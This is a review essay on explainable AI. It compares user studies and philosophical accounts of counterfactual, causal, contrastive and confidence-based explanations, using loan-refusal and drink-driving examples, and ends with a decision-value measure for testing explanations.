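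Each experiment also compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. Half the participants used the drink-driving app. The other half used the same app relabelled to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle, with pH in place of units of alcohol and a technical rating in place of a full stomach.

In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanations were. They then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as clearly more helpful, but predicted equally well with either form of explanation. Familiarity with the topic affected their accuracy more. They correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about driving and 56% of those about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

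In the second experiment, 173 people read the same explanations, then imagined that each new case was about themselves and decided for themselves whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. They also rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

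People made better decisions with counterfactuals in 8 of the 16 cases and with causal explanations in 6, and the other 2 showed little difference. The counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe to go ahead, and the causal group agreed about 8 points more often when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it in the safe cases ("you would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation mentions it in the unsafe ones.

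The counterfactual group may have scored higher because it was bolder, not because it understood the app better. Agreeing with the app meant driving in the safe cases and staying put in the unsafe ones, so this group was readier to drive in both. Participants were cautious overall and made more mistakes in the safe cases, so anything that made them bolder would have raised their score. On either reading, the result is a poor argument for putting counterfactuals in refusal letters, because a refusal is a bad outcome and the causal wording did better after bad outcomes.

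The last two experiments reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations, so that drinking less, for example, put people over the limit. In one, 184 people predicted the decisions, and in the other, 186 made their own. Counterfactuals no longer had an advantage in helpfulness or accuracy. People using the driving app rated the explanations as unhelpful and matched its decisions only 42% or 43% of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what the app had shown them. People using the chemical app had no such knowledge to rely on and matched its decisions 52% or 53% of the time.

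Prediction is therefore an imperfect test of understanding, because someone who correctly predicts the output of an app whose outputs make sense may know how the app works or may only know about drinking.

### From the model to the world

People easily mistake a counterfactual about a model for one about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, looked for this mistake in two experiments with 364 people. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary, and they considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary (an advanced degree), some are unrelated to it (an office plant), and some are more likely to result from a higher salary than to cause one (a penthouse apartment).

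One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether people who have it also earn more, and on whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary.

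In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the factors than either of the other groups. But they did not consider the factors significantly better *predictors* of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated both results. In the first experiment, willingness did not increase for the degree or for working in a different sector, which people were already willing to recommend.

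The experiment produced the same confusion between the tool and the borrowers. The statement about the office plant was true of the imaginary AI system, but people took it as a reason to buy a plant. Mandel and Spellman, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, suggest that counterfactuals may affect causal beliefs by changing how probable people think the imagined alternatives were, and so whether they think cause and effect go together. That can't easily explain why Tešić and Hahn's participants became more willing to act, because there was no significant further change in how far they thought the factors and salary went together.

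Tešić and Hahn attribute the effect to the counterfactual form, but they did not include a group that read "because Tom has no office plant". Any explanation that singled out the plant might have had the same effect. They also asked participants for a recommendation rather than asking directly about causes, and a participant might recommend a plant because it can't hurt.

In the second experiment, half the participants also saw a warning. Of these, the people who read counterfactuals were told that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor doesn't necessarily cause a higher salary, and that the explanations were about correlations too. With this warning, they were less willing to recommend the factors, and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

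So a warning can help, at least under favourable conditions. The warning participants saw had its own page, was followed by a reminder before the questions, and nearly told them how to answer. A line of small print at the end of a refusal letter would probably help less.

### Smart homes, loans and house prices

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared causal and counterfactual explanations in smart buildings, where simple rules control the lights, doors and heating. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six puzzling scenes and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation ranked higher overall. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the building was doing. On a five-point scale, they rated the language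 of the causal explanations much higher (4.2 against 2.9) and the content of the two about equally (3.5 against 3.7).

Some pairs of explanations differed more in content than others. In one scene, the explanations were that the door was locked because it was before 8:30, and that it would have been open if it had not been before 8:30. Both give the same information. In another, one explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room, and the other was that they would have been at 100% if somebody had connected a device to the projector. Only the second gives people a way to change the lighting. A ranking that combines such pairs can't show whether people preferred a grammatical form or more useful information, and 17 people are too few to analyze each scene separately.

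In a larger trial, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people acted as loan officers and accepted or rejected eight applications. Some had no help, and some saw an AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy. The rest saw the same information plus one of four explanations: similar past cases, feature scores, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

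In Cau and Spano's study, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores. Cau and Spano write that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had decided in advance to treat only p-values below 0.01 as significant, and the p-value for counterfactuals was 0.0149.

Cau and Spano conclude from a follow-up analysis that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right, but may also have made them less accurate in those cases. These conclusions contradict each other, because accepting a correct prediction is making a correct decision. Their figures are consistent if counterfactuals made little difference when the AI was right and helped people to overrule it when it was wrong. That would be valuable, particularly as contrastive explanations did not help people to spot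 the AI's mistakes in the exercise experiment described earlier. But the analysis was unplanned, and the AI was wrong about only three of the eight loans.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether a counterfactual works better as a range than as a single value. An explanation of a house's predicted price might then give a range of living areas that would have led to a lower prediction, instead of one exact figure. Their 236 participants received no explanation, feature scores, single-value counterfactuals or ranges, and completed three tasks:

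- In the first, they estimated the true price of a house with the AI's prediction and the explanation in front of them. Only the people with ranges did significantly better than those without explanations.
- In the second, they had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction from the house's features alone. No group did significantly better than another at either.
- In the third, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. The people with ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

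Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but their comparison found no significant difference between the types. Single values also came close to being significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.079). Results from the second task suggest that people had not learned how the model worked. They made better use of a prediction while the explanation was on screen, but could not reproduce the model's behaviour once the explanation was gone.

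### Stated confidence alongside an explanation

Few experiments vary an epistemic explanation together with another kind. Cau and Spano's loan trial varied both the style of explanation and the AI's stated confidence, which was low for half the applications (9% to 43%) and high for the other half (68% to 85%). People followed the AI much more often when its confidence was high, and found those decisions easier. The style of explanation did not significantly change the effect of confidence on reliance, difficulty or accuracy.

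The confidence figures were poor evidence about these particular loans. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was right about two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they relied on the figure anyway. (They did make more correct decisions on the high-confidence loans, which may simply have been easier.)

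Cau and Spano report that earlier studies of income prediction and speed dating also found that people trust an AI more when its stated confidence is high. The income-prediction study found no evidence that the confidence figures made people's decisions more accurate. It is less clear whether the effect of confidence depends on the kind of explanation. In an earlier stock-trading experiment led by Cau, when the AI was wrong but highly confident, people followed it more often if the explanation used similar cases rather than feature scores or rules. The loan trial did not find such an interaction. Both experiments gave confidence only as a percentage, so neither tested how people respond to a fuller epistemic explanation, such as "80%, based on five past borrowers".

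### Which findings have been repeated

The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured, and on whether they compared counterfactuals with causal explanations or with nothing.

| Measure | Counterfactual against causal | Counterfactual against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | higher (Warren and colleagues; Celar and Byrne), but not for a faulty app; mixed (Trapp and colleagues) | no significant difference (Warren and colleagues) |
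| Predicting the AI | no significant difference (Warren and colleagues; Celar and Byrne) | small gain (Warren and colleagues); no gain (Röber and colleagues) |
| People's own judgements | small, uneven gain (Celar and Byrne) | gain for ranges only (Röber and colleagues); near miss (Cau and Spano) |
| Acting on features in the world | not compared | readier to act, in two experiments (Tešić and Hahn) |

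The preference for counterfactuals over causal explanations has the most support. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, adds experiments with 136 and 211 people to the study of 127. It reports that users again preferred counterfactuals, which helped them understand the AI slightly better than causal explanations did. However, most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers in Dublin, and much of it from the drink-driving app. The smart-building study, by a different group, found no overall preference, but it was very small.

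How much people like an explanation is also a doubtful guide to its quality. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals. Their satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether they believed it would work. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports a similar preference in causal explanations. People preferred to explain symptoms by a disease that medication can treat rather than by one with no known treatment, although whether a disease is treatable has no bearing on whether the patient has it. An applicant may likewise prefer an explanation that offers hope over one that is complete.

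Two separate studies found that counterfactuals help people predict an AI no better than causal explanations do. Both had about 40 to 50 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one, so their results are compatible with the slight advantage that the thesis reports.

The evidence for an effect of counterfactual explanations on people's own decisions comes mainly from one experiment, and other evidence suggests that the effect may be partly persuasion. In five of Dai's experiments, which involved risky choices, people who read a counterfactual explanation switched from the usual choice to an unusual one that an AI had proposed. This influence is desirable only if the AI's proposal is good.

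Participants were ready to act on a model's features in both of Tešić and Hahn's experiments. The second experiment was nearly three times as large as the first, but both used the same nine factors and the same friend. The evidence that the warning worked comes only from the second. The obvious next experiment would add a group that reads causal explanations, to test whether the mistake comes from the word "if" or from any sentence that links an office plant to a salary.

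## How researchers classify explanations, and whether four labels are enough

In the experiments with the drink-driving app, some people got causal explanations and others got counterfactual ones, as if an explanation had to be one or the other. Surveys of explainable AI differ on whether that's true, and on whether contrastive and counterfactual explanations are different things. Many surveys don't count a statement of confidence as an explanation.

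### Where surveys put the four kinds

*A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* (Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which account for "why the output of the algorithms is not any different", from counterfactual ones, which account for how the output could be changed. It also coins the word "contfactual" for places where either term would do. Stepin's 2023 thesis, *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the full survey and adds that counterfactual explanations are a sub-group of contrastive ones if we set causality aside. Stepin has therefore treated the two as separate types, as one family, and as a type and its sub-type.

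The survey found similar disagreement among psychologists. Lombrozo treated contrastive and counterfactual explanations as equivalent, while McGill and Klein separated them by the question asked. For McGill and Klein, asking what set an employee who failed apart from colleagues who didn't is contrastive, and asking whether she would still have failed if she had been a man is counterfactual. Their contrastive question compares real people, so it isn't clear where they would put "Why did the tool refuse me rather than approve me?", which is about one person and an outcome that never happened.

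Miller's finding that people ask "why this rather than that?" has also led researchers to merge the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual". *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) takes the finding as a sign that people need counterfactual explanations, although Miller distinguishes the two.

Sovrano and colleagues class contrastive explanations as non-causal and define them as "counterfactual explanations on events instead of the causes of events". Shortly afterwards, they report that Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a way to give *causal* explanations under the GDPR. Contrastive explanations aren't always non-causal. In the lending tool example, the answer to "Why refusal rather than approval?" (row 4) is the missing deposit, which is a but-for cause of the refusal.

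Confidence gets much less attention. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) collects research directions from 58 papers, most of them surveys. Causal explanations have their own entry, and contrastive and counterfactual explanations share one. "Communicating uncertainties" is a separate entry, with only two of the 58 papers cited. Yet according to *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, most users want help checking a decision once they realise that the AI's output is only probable. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave uncertainty out of explainable AI, since the probability that a prediction is correct directly helps anyone who has to act on it.

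### Classifying the software

Many taxonomies avoid these disputes by classifying the methods that produce explanations. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers and found four approaches. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, some by what they produce, and some by general properties, such as whether a method explains one output or the whole model. The rest combine these.

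Researchers often put the same method in different categories. One taxonomy lists counterfactual explanations under "local explanation" and another under "example-based explanation". Both labels fit, because a counterfactual explains a single output by giving an example of a different input. LIME has been classified as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification and a measure of feature importance. Speith objects that authors often present such categories as mutually exclusive when a method can belong to several, and proposes a combined taxonomy that lists each method under several headings.

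Speith's headings help someone choosing software, but they don't distinguish the four kinds of explanation. Suppose a program changes one answer on the applicant's form and the tool then approves the loan. The program could report "With a deposit, the tool would have approved you" or "The tool refused you rather than approving you because you had no deposit." Under Speith's headings, both are explanations of a single output, made after training by altering the input, and presented as text. They might differ under "result", where one could count as an example and the other as a measure of feature relevance. No heading covers the claim made about the refusal, or how reliable the refusal is.

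### Yao's four purposes

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by how we should evaluate them, which depends on what someone wants to change. For example, a developer may want to change a particular output, while a regulator may want to change the rules for using the model. The table applies Yao's four types to the lending tool.

| Type | Purpose | For the refusal in row 4 |
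|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Find what in the model led to this output | The file had neither a deposit nor a guarantor |
| Expectation | Know how the model behaves in general | The tool never refuses anyone with a guarantor |
| Explication | Help a person understand the output | A letter about the deposit that the applicant can follow |
| Role | Justify using the model for this job | Why the lender lets a program refuse loans, and who can overrule it |

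Yao compares diagnostic explanations to the flight recorder from a crashed plane. The recorder may show which readings were abnormal, but investigators also look at the crew, maintenance and regulations, and recommend changes. Yao counts LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic tools and suggests calling them "diagnostics" instead of "explanations" so that people don't give them too much authority.

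Statements of confidence have no type of their own. They are closest to expectation explanations, for which Yao cites work on neural networks that can detect when their predictions are unreliable. But a guarantee about the model's general behaviour doesn't show the applicant in row 4 how much evidence there is about borrowers like them.

Diagnostic and explication explanations are better treated as two tests for the same sentence than as separate types, because a sentence in a refusal letter should be both true of the tool and understandable to the applicant. Yao accepts that what we tell people must match what happened in the model, and that we can judge truth and understandability separately.

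Role explanations cover something the four labels do not. An applicant could know what caused the refusal, what would have changed it and how reliable it is, and still ask what entitles the lender to leave the decision to a program. Sovrano and colleagues think the GDPR requires a similar justification. The four labels are enough for questions about how an output came about and how far to believe it, but not for questions about whether anyone should have used it.

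### Buchholz's means and ends

For Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an explanation is a means to an end, and researchers disagree about methods largely because they have different ends in mind. Buchholz describes each case by its topic (what needs explaining), its stakeholder (who needs it), its goal (why they need it) and its instrument (how to provide it). The first three should determine the fourth. The same refusal then calls for several explanations:

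| Stakeholder | Topic | Goal | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which answers led to the refusal | Contest a mistake | The recorded answers that counted, with a counterfactual for each |
| Applicant | Which actions would lead to approval | Get the loan | An action, with its effects on the rest of the file |
| Loan officer | How reliable the refusal is | Decide whether to overrule it | A probability and the number of past borrowers behind it |
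| Developer | What happened inside the program | Repair a fault | Experiments on the program's internal steps |

In Buchholz's own classification, "counterfactual statements" appear only as an instrument. In one example, Anne believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. The bank could correct her belief with a counterfactual ("with the right figure, we would have approved you") or by telling her about the typing error.

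Buchholz concludes that counterfactual statements are suitable for contesting a decision but ought not to be used for recourse, which is too strong a restriction. Karimi and colleagues proved that ordinary counterfactual advice leads to the file it describes when the features it changes don't affect any others, as with "save 5,000 more" in their loan example. Buchholz's own principle, that a more precise end gives a more precise choice of instrument, would allow for this exception.

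Buchholz also complains that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act specified the purpose of the explanations they require. The Court of Justice has since ruled that the main purpose under the GDPR is to let people contest the decision.

### Four aspects of one answer

The surveys' disagreements are easier to understand if the four labels describe different aspects of an explanation rather than rival types. "Causal" describes a relation between the output and whatever brought it about, "contrastive" the form of a question, "counterfactual" the form of a statement, and "epistemic" the support for a claim. On this reading, an explanation can be both causal and counterfactual.

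If this is right, one explanation should fit all four labels. Suppose a lender's tool refers an applicant to a loan officer whenever it has records of fewer than 50 similar borrowers. One applicant receives this explanation: "We referred you rather than deciding ourselves because we have records of only five borrowers like you. With 50, we would have decided." The shortage of records caused the referral, explains why the tool made a referral instead of a decision, and is the condition the counterfactual changes. It is also the reason to have little confidence in any prediction about this applicant.

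In most cases, however, the epistemic part is a separate claim. "With a deposit, the tool would have approved you rather than refusing you" is causal, contrastive and counterfactual, but the applicant can't learn from it how reliable the refusal is. The lender could add "but we have only 60 past loans to go on", and either claim could be true without the other. One fact about how the output came about is often enough for the first three labels, but the epistemic label usually requires a second fact, about the evidence.

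If the labels describe different aspects, each should also be able to apply without the others, and simple examples show that they can:

- The deposit in row 1 is part of a cause of escaping refusal, although the applicant would have escaped it without the deposit too.
- "If the tool had approved you, you would have had a deposit" is a true counterfactual about row 4 on a backtracking reading, but approval doesn't cause deposits.
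- "Why is 7 a prime number and 9 not?" is a contrastive question, and its answer (9 is divisible by 3) involves no causes.
- A barometer's good record is a reason to trust its forecast, but it doesn't bring about the storm.

Several authors support at least part of this view. Yao holds that the relevant causes depend on the contrast the questioner has in mind, so the contrast helps select causes and isn't an alternative to them. Stepin's thesis notes that on causal accounts, a counterfactual explanation also counts as contrastive if it meets Lipton's difference condition. Sovrano and colleagues, however, treat causal and contrastive explanations as rival types, and Páez has argued that counterfactual statements aren't contrastive explanations at all.

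A weaker version of Páez's point still holds. The labels can overlap without being interchangeable, so the surveys that merge contrastive and counterfactual explanations also lose a distinction.

### Does a model have reasons?

People often explain a decision by giving the decision-maker's reasons. If a loan officer refuses someone "because they had no deposit", we learn what the officer thought counted against the loan. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the same words about a machine-learning tool don't give this kind of explanation, though they seem to.

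Graff considers two views of what reasons are. On the first, they depend on states of the decision-maker that cause decisions or dispose someone towards them. But it is unclear how any state of a black-box model could amount to *treating* a missing deposit as a point against lending. On the second view, giving someone's reasons shows the decision in a good light from their perspective, which requires recognisable beliefs and concerns. The officer can explain why deposits should matter by saying that people who save tend to repay. The tool's table contains no such answer, and neither does a program that explains the table. Graff concludes that we do better to think of these explanations as causal, and that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

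Graff names Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, as explicit defenders of the opposite view, that explainable AI can show a model's reasons. One argument for treating models and people alike is that human decisions are opaque too. Nobody traces a loan officer's brain activity, and we usually accept a simplified statement of the officer's reasons, so perhaps we should accept the same from software. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this argument because people who give a reason often regulate their later behaviour to fit it. An officer who has told one applicant that the deposit was decisive is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Explanation software puts no such pressure on the model. This matters little for the lending tool, whose fixed table treats identical applicants the same anyway, but more for a language model, which may give a reason in one conversation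 and ignore it in the next.

A different kind of reason is easier to defend. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that explainable AI can justify an opaque system's outputs by providing public reasons, which are reasons for us to accept an output and need not be the model's own. Buchholz describes a program by Hendricks and colleagues that classifies a bird as a western grebe and justifies the label by citing the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. A birdwatcher can check these features against the picture and a field guide, and they support the classification even if the network never used the eye. Graff and Peters can therefore both be right, as long as nobody presents a justification as an account of what the model did.

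### Explanation or understanding?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". He argues that scientific explanations must be true, and that much of what the field calls explanation is not true. For example, a surrogate model imitates a complicated model with a simple one, so it is bound to be wrong somewhere.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that complexity doesn't make a phenomenon unexplainable. On their view, we could deduce a neural network's output from its input and a list of every weight (a number adjusted in training), and this would still be an explanation, though a very long one. Páez replies that nobody could understand how the weights relate to the input features. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well.

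The second point confuses whether the training data determine a network's weights with whether anyone can know those weights. The data can't determine them, but anyone with a copy of the network can read them. The first point is stronger, but it shows only that the full list would be useless to a reader. Erasmus and colleagues could accept that, since they say their claim isn't about how good an explanation is.

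Requiring explanations to be true also excludes fewer of them than Páez suggests. "With a deposit, the tool would have approved you" is exactly true, and anyone who can run the tool can confirm it. His objection applies to surrogate models and to approximations such as LIME's linear formula. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, likewise contrast surrogates with formal methods, such as computing sufficient reasons, which come with logical guarantees.

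Páez proposes measuring understanding by how successfully a person uses the system, which has the advantage of being observable. But people can succeed for reasons other than understanding, like the participants who predicted the drink-driving app's decisions from what they already knew about alcohol. Successful use is worth measuring in addition to an explanation's truth, but not as a substitute for it.

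### From label to test

A developer needs a classification that determines how to check an explanation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) similarly recommends designing each explanation method to answer a specific question. It compares explanation methods to statistical quantities such as confidence intervals, which have an agreed interpretation, whereas researchers often publish new explanation methods without discussing what their results mean.

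Two explanations that use the word "because" can require different tests. Buchholz also describes a self-driving system by Kim and colleagues that generates sentences explaining its movements, which might state, for example, that the car is moving forward because its lane is clear. This explanation has the same form as the sentence about the grebe, but it is meant to describe the system's internal state. Developers must therefore test whether the network responds to cars in the lane, for instance by adding one to the image. They need a bird expert to test the grebe sentence as a justification.

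Once a claim has passed the test for its truth, the purpose determines a second test. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to measure an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. They prove that an ideal decision-maker, who already has the case's features and the model's prediction and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Such explanations can help real people only because people don't make full use of the information in front of them. The most an explanation could add is therefore

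$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_X$ is the ideal decision-maker's average result with the features and $R_\varnothing$ is the best average result from treating every case alike.

Suppose a loan officer has 200 applicants, half of them with deposits. The lender gains 1 unit from each loan repaid and loses 3 from each default. If 10 of the applicants with deposits and 30 of those without would default, approving everyone brings in 160 − 120 = 40 units, while approving only people with deposits brings in 90 − 30 = 60. An explanation that helped the officer use the deposit information better could add as much as 20 units, or 0.1 per applicant.

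Now suppose 19 of those with deposits and 21 of those without would default. Lending to either group is profitable, so the best policy is to approve everyone, and knowing who has a deposit doesn't improve the decision. If developers tested explanations on this task and found no improvement, they would have learned nothing about the explanations. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating $\Delta$ before recruiting participants.
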